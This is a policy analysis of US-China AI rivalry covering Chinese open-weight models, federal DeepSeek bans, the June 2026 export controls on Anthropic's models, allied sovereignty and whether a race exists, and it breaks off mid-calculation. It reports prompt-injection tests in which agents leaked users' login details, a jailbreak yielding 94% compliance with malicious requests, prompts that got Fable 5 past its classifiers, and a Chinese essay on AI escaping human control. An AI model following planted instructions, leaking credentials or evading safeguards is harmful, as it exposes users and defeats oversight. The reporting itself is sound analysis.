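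Censorship also affects downloaded models, because training builds it into the weights. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The ratio alone doesn't show how often this happens, since the rates could be 4% and 1% or 80% and 20%. Censorship matters a great deal to a school or a news service but very little to a programmer. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to answer differently, which customers of a closed service cannot do.

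DeepSeek's models have also been easier for attackers to hijack. Attackers can plant instructions in web pages or emails that an agent reads. In CAISI's tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions, and some sent out users' login details in a simulation. Anyone who downloads the weights gets this weakness too. However, CAISI tested models from 2025, and newer ones may be better.

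The risk that people will remove a model's safeguards arises mainly when its weights are published. The owner of a closed service can filter requests and ban abusers, but once the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and chips can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Attackers hardly needed to do this with DeepSeek's 2025 models, because a common jailbreaking technique made even the most secure one comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

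Moonshot tried to deal with this by removing security-related material from two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company had found the model getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it. On Moonshot's own test of attacks on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, a version trained with the material succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the published version succeeded on 81%.

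The failure rate doubled, but the published model still succeeds four times out of five, and other people can train the missing material back in. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows how much hacking ability comes from ordinary programming data, which a company cannot remove without ruining the model for its customers.

Moonshot justified publication by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Whether that makes it safe depends on who could already have used those models to attack someone. In the mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, publication adds

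q · e^(−λt)

to a group's expected ability after t years, where q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the rate at which the group would have found a substitute anyway. With the paper's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, publication adds 39% of q for the attackers after one year and 50% for the defenders. Petty criminals, who might never have found a substitute, gain nearly all of it. Moonshot's argument is thus fairly good for state hackers, who have other options, and poor for petty criminals.

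### Bans on Chinese models

The US Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) reports that the department issued the order in July 2026 but did not make it public until October. The order was issued under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains and also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek, according to *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). It exempts national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions.

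ChinaTechNews' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that the department was concerned that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that the authorities there might access American data. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) adds the risk of malware. The concern about data access is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's own service, but it doesn't apply to an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. A ban on such products has to be justified by hidden behaviour or poor security, and those arguments would also apply to other Chinese developers that the order leaves out.

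The wider ban is also difficult to enforce. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that agencies will struggle to track DeepSeek inside other companies' products. Cursor's users had to find out for themselves that Composer 2 was based on Kimi, and agency buyers may be no better informed. The order does not affect private use.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the US ban on DeepSeek discriminatory and said it would take "all necessary measures" against actions that caused real harm (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

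### American open-weight models

American companies have begun to offer alternatives. In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had been "on the wrong side of history". Nvidia followed with Nemotron 3 in March 2026. But Meta moved towards closed models, which Luong attributes partly to fears that Chinese companies were learning from Llama.

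The most capable American response to the Chinese models so far is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026 under its own licence. TrustList's *Ergo* lists 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and a smallest file of 626 gigabytes. That would fit in the memory of about five H200s, compared with about ten for Kimi K3.

In Amazon's (2026) comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of nine public benchmarks, while Ergo won all three of Amazon's internal tests. Amazon considers the internal tests more objective because it kept their data out of training. But they consist of work from Amazon's own businesses, which its developers presumably had in mind when they built Ergo. On the internal programming test, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and Kimi $1.58. Ergo also solved more tasks, so its cost per solved task was about 20% lower. At least for this kind of work, Kimi therefore lacks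 the price advantage that is the usual reason for choosing a Chinese model.

Amazon's open-weight model Ergo may be less convenient to run outside Amazon. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easily others can run it, because Amazon optimised it for its own chips. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Amazon's cloud service will offer a mode that runs several times faster on a new Amazon chip. Amazon, like Alibaba, earns money when customers run its free model on its cloud, and either company could keep its next model closed.

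## Alarm in Western governments and dependence on American models

Amazon published Ergo less than five months after Moonshot's Kimi K3 led many people in Washington to doubt that America was still ahead. DeepSeek's R1 had caused similar alarm in January 2025. In June 2026, a month before Kimi K3, the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, which gave America's allies a reason to worry about depending on the United States as well as about China.

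### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 and reported that it matched OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model on sale, in mathematics and programming. Commentators combined this with the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek had reported for V3, and concluded that a small Chinese company had built a frontier model for very little money. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its value by nearly $600 billion. President Trump described R1 as a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

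The claim about R1's ability was accurate. By Raschka's count it was 130 days behind the best closed model, and more than a year later Luong still described it as near the frontier. The claim about its cost was misleading, since the $5.6 million covered only one training run. Investors were also wrong to infer that AI companies would need fewer chips. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025, and Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their loss within a month. A company can spend its savings on a better model, as Moonshot later did with Kimi K3.

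Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text category and cost 40% less. Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

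Share prices fell the next day, though Nvidia's fell far less than it had after R1. By early afternoon in New York it was down 1.2%, according to Fortune (2026). TSMC had lost 7%, SoftBank (a large investor in OpenAI) 9%, and the Chinese developer Z.ai almost 30%. Investors probably sold Z.ai because they saw Kimi K3 as a stronger competitor to its GLM models, rather than because they thought China was catching up with America.

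Kimi K3 was also only one of several causes. The Next Web listed disappointing company results, the war with Iran and fears about interest rates. South Korea's main share index, in which memory-chip makers weigh heavily, lost 34% in 25 trading days, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026), published on 29 July, so its fall began about three weeks before Kimi K3 came out. The Next Web thought Kimi had amplified the same worry as in 2025, that if good models are free, the biggest cloud companies may never earn back what they spend on data centres. The 2025 scare had evidently not deterred them, as that spending had reached about $700 billion.

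Within weeks it was clear that the United States still led. British and American testers found Kimi K3 far behind in hacking, and it was between one and six months behind on general indexes. A gap of weeks was a fair description of front-end coding, where Kimi K3 beat a model that Anthropic had released 37 days earlier, but commentators had applied it to AI as a whole. Moonshot kept its promise to publish the model's weights, which mattered more to most users than first place in a ranking.

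American officials responded differently to R1 and Kimi K3. A few months after R1, Washington tightened the chip rules. After Kimi K3, officials accused Moonshot of distillation and discussed restricting Chinese models in the United States. American technology companies disagreed about such restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter of 22 July, on behalf of 179 founders and companies, that asked the government to keep open models available to American developers. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published and were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Each side's position suited its business, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to such models.

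### The comparison with Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a year the United States had set up NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had voted money for scientific education.

Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik describes the surprise well. In both cases, Americans had taken a technical lead for granted until a single public event made them doubt it. People could also observe both achievements for themselves, Sputnik with a suitable radio and R1 with a browser. Sputnik then led Americans to overestimate their rival, a parallel Andreessen may not have intended. Politicians warned of a "missile gap" until American intelligence concluded in 1961 that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles. People made a similar mistake when they believed that R1 had cost $5.6 million, taking a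 real achievement as proof of a much larger one.

But Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas R1 and Kimi K3 matched what American models could already do. The United States was the follower in the satellite race, launching its own 119 days after Sputnik, about as long as R1 lagged behind the American model it matched. China has a better claim to a Sputnik moment. The investor Kai-Fu Lee used the phrase for the victories of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie in May 2017, two months before Beijing published its national AI plan.

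Sputnik was a secret government project, and its rocket could have carried a nuclear warhead to an American city. R1 came from a private company that published the weights and a technical report, so American laboratories could start using its methods the same week.

The comparison is weakest on what governments did next, because the main American programme was under way before most politicians had heard of DeepSeek. Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January 2025. He ordered an AI Action Plan on 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell.

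### The American programme apart from chips

The US government published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its aim, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, was "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It recommended more than 90 actions, including removing regulations, speeding up the construction of data centres and power plants, and selling American AI abroad. The plan gave agencies instructions but had no budget or legal force of its own. It told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the resulting evaluations, published since September 2025, are among the best evidence of how good those models are. The plan also encouraged open-weight models. OpenAI released two a fortnight later, but it had announced them in the spring.

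An executive order signed the same day directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems. Under the programme, groups of American companies offer foreign countries chips, data centres, models, security and applications as one package, and the government can help with loans and guarantees. A country that buys the package has less reason to buy from China later. In October 2025 the department asked companies for advice on the programme's design. The best-known deal of this kind, a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, dates from May 2025, before the order.

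Washington has also formed Pax Silica, an alliance to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the UK and Israel, and India joined in February 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

Limits on investment in China have had less effect than their wording suggests. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule from the Biden administration has barred Americans from many kinds of investment in Chinese developers of AI systems that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Investors must report deals involving systems above 10²³ operations. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, falls just under the limit for a ban, while a model like MiniMax M4 would probably exceed it. But the rule exempts shares that trade on a stock exchange, including those of MiniMax and Z.ai, and it has little effect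 on companies such as Alibaba that don't need outside investors. Congress wrote investment limits into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new rules.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security of frontier models. It set up a framework under which developers can give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to trusted partners. Participation is voluntary (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026), and the threshold for which models qualify is classified (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that this leaves the government to improvise with powers written for other purposes, such as export controls. The government used such powers ten days after the June order.

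### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests related to hacking and other dangerous subjects. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners, for finding and fixing flaws in software.

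Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells its models, then found prompts that got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks it was supposed to withhold. *How a warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on Thursday. Officials then had several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

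At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because Anthropic could not check nationalities, it switched both models off for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

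The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a published rule. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this stretched existing doctrine, under which online access to American software, like rented computing power, had not generally counted as an export.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate.

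Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had been given 90 minutes to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had written a working demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

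The two accounts differ mainly over how serious the jailbreak was. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese model could already give attackers everything that withdrawing Fable 5 kept from them. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. But it also says that researchers at CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has published neither its evidence nor the letter.

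Concern about China may have been another reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak. A single anonymous source is thin evidence, and the order would have been an odd response, since Anthropic already barred users in China and the order also shut out the British and the Japanese.

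A ban by nationality is also a poor response to a jailbreak, because American criminals can use one as easily as foreign ones. The order most likely took this form because export controls give the government power over what foreigners receive, and no law allowed it to recall an unsafe model.

Some critics suspected a political motive behind the order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, refused to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about security. Later in June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. This suggests that officials were not worried only about Anthropic,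 although they had given Anthropic an order rather than a request.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

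American critics thought the order helped China. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that banning Fable while selling China the chips to develop its own version was "a gift to China", according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*.

### Why allies concluded that supply can stop

The cut-off lasted only 19 days, and customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so most of them lost little in practice. But the way it happened alarmed allied governments. Washington gave no warning and at first made no exception for allies. Companies that had bought the models through the big American cloud services lost access at the same moment, usually with no right to compensation. When access returned, selected American organisations got it first. British hospitals and researchers lost Fable 5 along with everybody else, even though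 the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards before launch.

The order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met in France. President Macron called it a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026) and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory, telling the meeting that safe access to the best models was in both sides' interest (The National, 2026).

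Citing diplomatic sources, Rose, Rinke and Payne reported in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* that the G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Such a deal would make a sudden cut-off less likely, but Washington would still decide who was trusted and could attach conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

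They compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal deliberately. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. No promise could guarantee that the United States would never cut off GPS, and the same is true of access to AI models.

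American companies have a strong reason to keep foreign customers. They earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Macron warned that they would lose value if access could go on and off like a light switch. But in June Anthropic wanted to keep selling and could not, so allies have to trust the American government as well as the company.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese models instead of American ones. It is hard to tell how many customers switched because of the order. Kimi K3 appeared 15 days after Fable 5 returned, and a better, cheaper Chinese model would have attracted customers anyway.

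### What technological sovereignty requires

Technological sovereignty is a country's ability to keep using a technology on its own terms if foreign companies or governments withdraw their help. Politicians use the phrase for anything from complete self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers, so it is more useful to ask which parts of an AI system a country controls. The costs below are mostly Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates.

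| Form of control | Protects against | Still depends on others for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning data centres | A foreign cloud company ending its service | Models and chips | $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips |
| Running open weights | The loss of a closed model | Newer models and chips | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Training a model | Foreign developers no longer publishing | Chips | A few million dollars to adapt an open model, hundreds of millions for a frontier one |
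| Making chips | A refusal to sell chips | Machines, materials and memory | $20 billion or more for one leading factory |

A country does not have to climb these in order. South Korea makes the memory for the world's best AI chips but trains no frontier model. Owning a data centre gives little protection against an order like the one in June if the only good model it runs is a closed American one. The Center for a New American Security found that countries that build national data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly end up dependent on another part of the American supply chain.

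Running open-weight models on its own chips is a government's cheapest real protection against dependence on American models. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $2.6 million at $40,000 each, not counting the building and power. A government would need many such sets to serve its hospitals and ministries, but $100 million would buy the chips for 39.

Training a frontier model is much harder, because the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A determined country can always afford to build a model as good as last year's best, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Such a model may be good enough for reading patients' records or sorting security alerts, but it is less adequate for a country whose attackers have this year's best.

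### Where each country stands

Every country considered here can run open-weight models. They differ in what else they control:

| | Data centres | Own models | Part in making chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Foreign companies supply about 70% of its cloud computing | Mistral, behind the American frontier | Lithography machines |
| United Kingdom | Small public capacity | Specialist companies; Google owns DeepMind | Chip design |
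| Japan | Growing | Domestic models as a fallback | Machines and materials |
| South Korea | Growing, on Nvidia chips | State-backed competition | High-bandwidth memory |
| India | Growing, partly with Emirati money | Sarvam, for Indian languages | Small |
| United Arab Emirates | Very large plans, on American terms | Falcon | None |
| Saudi Arabia | 2,200 megawatts planned | Arabic-language models | None |

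The European Commission had published its Technological Sovereignty Package nine days before the June order. The package aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and relies on €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not settled who will pay. Only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

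The EU also plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Five would have slightly fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2 has today. A single gigafactory could in theory train a model like MiniMax M4 in less than a week, so a shortage of chips would no longer explain Europe's lack of such a model. But Europe would still import the chips, and its industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry does.

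Mistral, a Paris company, is the EU's best candidate to use them. It trains general-purpose models from scratch, so it does not depend on American models, and it publishes many of the weights. It still depends on American hardware, having trained Mistral Large 3, its December 2025 flagship, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. In June it was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. Anthropic had raised $65 billion the month before and was worth about 40 times as much.

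Britain is strongest in evaluation. Its AI Security Institute can assess what a model can do, which helps a government choose suppliers but does not replace them. Isambard-AI, the country's most powerful public AI computer, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, enough to train a model like DeepSeek V3 in roughly three weeks. That would put Britain about where China was at the end of 2024.

Japan and South Korea are in a better position than one would expect from their models, because American AI companies need their machines, materials and memory. Japan is also backing Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027. The South Korean government chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build a national model. In January 2026 it dropped one of the favourites, the internet company Naver, largely because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Many "national" models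 elsewhere would fail such a strict test of sovereignty, since most countries adapt someone else's open weights.

India has concentrated on using AI. The government supports Sarvam, whose models work in Indian languages and serve health care and education, which seldom need the newest frontier model. Gulf states have spent far more. The Emirates have reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN plans to invest over $100 billion. Both countries have gained influence and capacity, but they still depend on American chips that Washington can refuse to license.

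### New challengers or customers

A real challenger would need a general-purpose model that foreigners choose over American and Chinese ones, and the means to train the next one. None of these countries has that yet. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the fifty top-ranked foundation models, the large general models that others build on, all come from the United States or China.

Mistral and Canada's Cohere come closest. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the G7 that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the first. Coming second is more realistic than overtaking OpenAI, but it would still require overtaking Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have more competitive models and release them for free. The German politician Sergey Lagodinsky has proposed that the EU pool its computing power with Canada, Britain, Australia and Singapore. This would help with the cost,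 but the partners would have to agree on who trains the model and who uses it first.

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford doubts that Europe should join the race. She argues for smaller, more efficient models and asks whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the expense. But the gap is wider on long or difficult tasks, so her argument is stronger for ordinary office work than for cyber defence.

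For now, most of these governments are customers choosing a supplier, and Chinese open-weight models improve their bargaining position. Washington could weaken that position if it started to decide which Chinese models its allies may use, as well as who may use Claude and GPT, because it could then cut an ally off from both. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained, and enough chips to run them.

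## Whether there is a race, and what winning it would bring

Washington's chip controls, investment limits and reluctance to regulate AI all rest partly on the idea that the United States is racing China to build the most powerful AI. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote that line but doubt that China is racing, and they fear that American talk of a race could start one.

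### What makes a rivalry a race

A race has a finish line and a prize for whoever crosses it first. In AI, people usually take the finish line to be artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the prize to be lasting dominance. If second place is worth little, a country should put speed ahead of almost everything else.

In an arms race, each side builds because the other does, and there may be no finish line at all. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described this with one equation for each country:

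dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' stocks of weapons. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's stock, and a and b measure how much the cost of its own stock holds it back. Each country's other reasons for building are represented by g and h. If kl is greater than ab, the countries' reactions to each other drive both stocks up without limit.

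Commercial competition can go on indefinitely. Toyota and Volkswagen have competed for decades without either expecting to win for good. In Richardson's terms, g and h account for most of the motive, because companies build what customers will pay for.

Spending on data centres looks mainly commercial. The largest American cloud companies spent several times as much as their Chinese counterparts in 2025 and then roughly doubled their spending. They could have spent much less if they had only wanted to stay ahead of China. They react mostly to customers and to each other.

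The competition over chips and raw materials looks more like an arms race. Washington restricted chip exports, Beijing pressed its companies to buy Chinese chips and tightened its control of rare earths, and Washington kept adding restrictions. But Beijing wanted its own chips before the restrictions began, so only part of its effort is a reaction to them.

### How the two governments behave

China's 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, which sounds like a race, but later policy is mostly about using AI. The AI Plus policy of 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and a country gains nothing special by reaching such a target first. In May 2026 Beijing described its relations with Washington as cooperation with "measured competition", according to CBA Newsroom's *Xi promotes ‘strategically stable’ ties after Trump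 summit* (2026).

Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. The best evidence for their view is that Beijing lets Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their best models, since a government racing to build a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let its rival download the latest version. China could also have a secret programme, but it would have to compete with the public one for scarce chips.

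Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to jacquesthibs,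 who adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

青原 proposes monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with room for industry to experiment, but does not propose slowing down. Two months earlier Beijing had dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering", according to the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), which argues that Chinese leaders worry more about people using AI to tear society apart. The *Qiushi* essay shows that the Party now lets its main journal discuss loss of control. It is weaker evidence of what China will build, since American companies have issued similar warnings while building as fast as they can.

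American officials talk about a race much more. In 2024 the congressional commission on China for which Luong later wrote recommended pursuing artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Some of them work for AI companies that benefit from the claim.

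Washington has not consistently acted as if it believed that a few months' lead in superintelligence would decide the century. If it did, a 25% share of the proceeds would not justify selling China the H200. Rendall and colleagues conclude only that the government has not kept to a policy of racing. Lobbying by exporters could explain the sales even if some officials do believe in the race.

On this evidence, the two countries are in a long commercial competition, with an arms race over chips and materials. That could change if either government becomes convinced that the other is rushing to develop frontier AI, because it would then have a reason to do the same.

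### Whether very capable AI gives decisive power

The argument for racing has four premises: that very capable AI will give decisive economic or military power, that a lead of a few months will be enough to secure it, that the leader will be able to keep it, and that American leadership will be better for the world than Chinese leadership.

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, supports the first premise. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasters now expect this much sooner. More than half of the experts saw at least an even chance that technology would then advance over ten times faster within five years. The first country to build such AI could pull far ahead in wealth and weapons. Its AI might also find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile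 defence, which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. A brilliant design also has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything.

Adoption is a similar bottleneck in the economy, which is why some people think it matters more than having the best model. Suppose the best American model makes the work it is used for 30% more productive, and the best Chinese model makes it 20% more productive. If Americans use AI for a fifth of their work and the Chinese use it for two-fifths, overall productivity rises by 6% in America and 8% in China. However, this argument gets weaker as AI improves, because a model that can do a whole job, including setting itself up, will spread much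 faster than one that people have to reorganise their work around.

### Whether a lead of months is enough

If AI capabilities double at a steady rate, a constant lag between the two countries does not give the leader a growing relative advantage. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on faster growth, which AI that speeds up AI research could provide.

A simple model makes ability inversely proportional to the time left before a takeoff date, so that each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. If the leader is d months from takeoff and its rival is m months behind, the leader's advantage is

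(d + m) / d.

A constant three-month lag goes from minor to overwhelming as the leader nears takeoff. The leader's advantage is 1.25 when takeoff is a year away, 4 when it is a month away, and 31 when it is three days away.

Progress has sped up. In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI could do was doubling about every seven months. In its November 2026 study the figure was 3.6 months, though the two studies used partly different tasks. But ability can't become infinite in reality, although it does in this model. Researchers, whether human or AI, also have to test their ideas by running experiments on chips, which takes time however clever they are.

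Even in the model, the rival's takeoff comes three months after the leader's, so the leader has three months to make its advantage permanent. In that time it could write software and break into computers, but it could hardly build factories or a missile shield. Much of the disagreement about racing is about whether the things a superintelligence could do quickly would be enough to stop the rival.

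### Whether the leader can keep its lead

The United States had the atomic bomb to itself from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That monopoly lasted far longer than any current American lead in AI, yet it did not stop the Soviet programme. Superintelligence might differ because, unlike a bomb, it could help its owner invent the next weapon. But it also seems harder to guard. Spies can copy a model's weights, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

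A rival that saw itself losing might also attack. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine them going to war over data centres that seem harmless. But they think war would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI improving explosively. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous because so many advanced chips come from there.

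Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument for racing in June 2024. He wanted a healthy American lead partly for safety reasons. He argued that a country well ahead could use some of its lead to pause and make its AI safe, and could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

No single company can use the whole national lead on its own. Suppose Anthropic is four weeks ahead of OpenAI and four months ahead of Moonshot. Anthropic can pause for only four weeks before OpenAI passes it, and the United States can use the full four months only if all its leading companies pause together. In his call to "pace the frontier", Dario Amodei accepted the need for some coordination. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call in September 2026, although a Straits Times columnist called the phrase "incredibly hollow".

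### Whose leadership would be better

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable because the technology could greatly help a government coerce and manipulate people. The United States has elections and independent courts, while China already builds censorship into its models. This is a strong reason to prefer American leadership, but it holds only if American institutions would survive superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

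Chinese writers describe American leadership as a means of holding others back. 青原 accuses "individual countries", a clear reference to the United States, of splitting the AI supply chain with export controls and forming exclusive clubs that ignore poorer countries. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, 周 (2026) writes that Washington treats AI as a tool of national security, and contrasts this with Chinese companies' free models. Both writers clearly favor China, and neither discusses how China uses its own control of rare earths. But America's allies made a similar complaint in June 2026, when they lost access to Claude Fable 5 overnight.

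There is also a gap in the argument. The fourth premise compares an American victory with a Chinese one, whereas governments have to choose between racing and not racing. If racing makes it more likely that nobody controls the result, this has to count against it. Suppose an American-led future is worth 100, a Chinese-led one 40, and a future in which people lose control of AI nothing. Without a race, the chance of losing control is 5%, and America otherwise leads with a chance of 70%. The expected value is

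0.95 × (0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 40) = 77.9.

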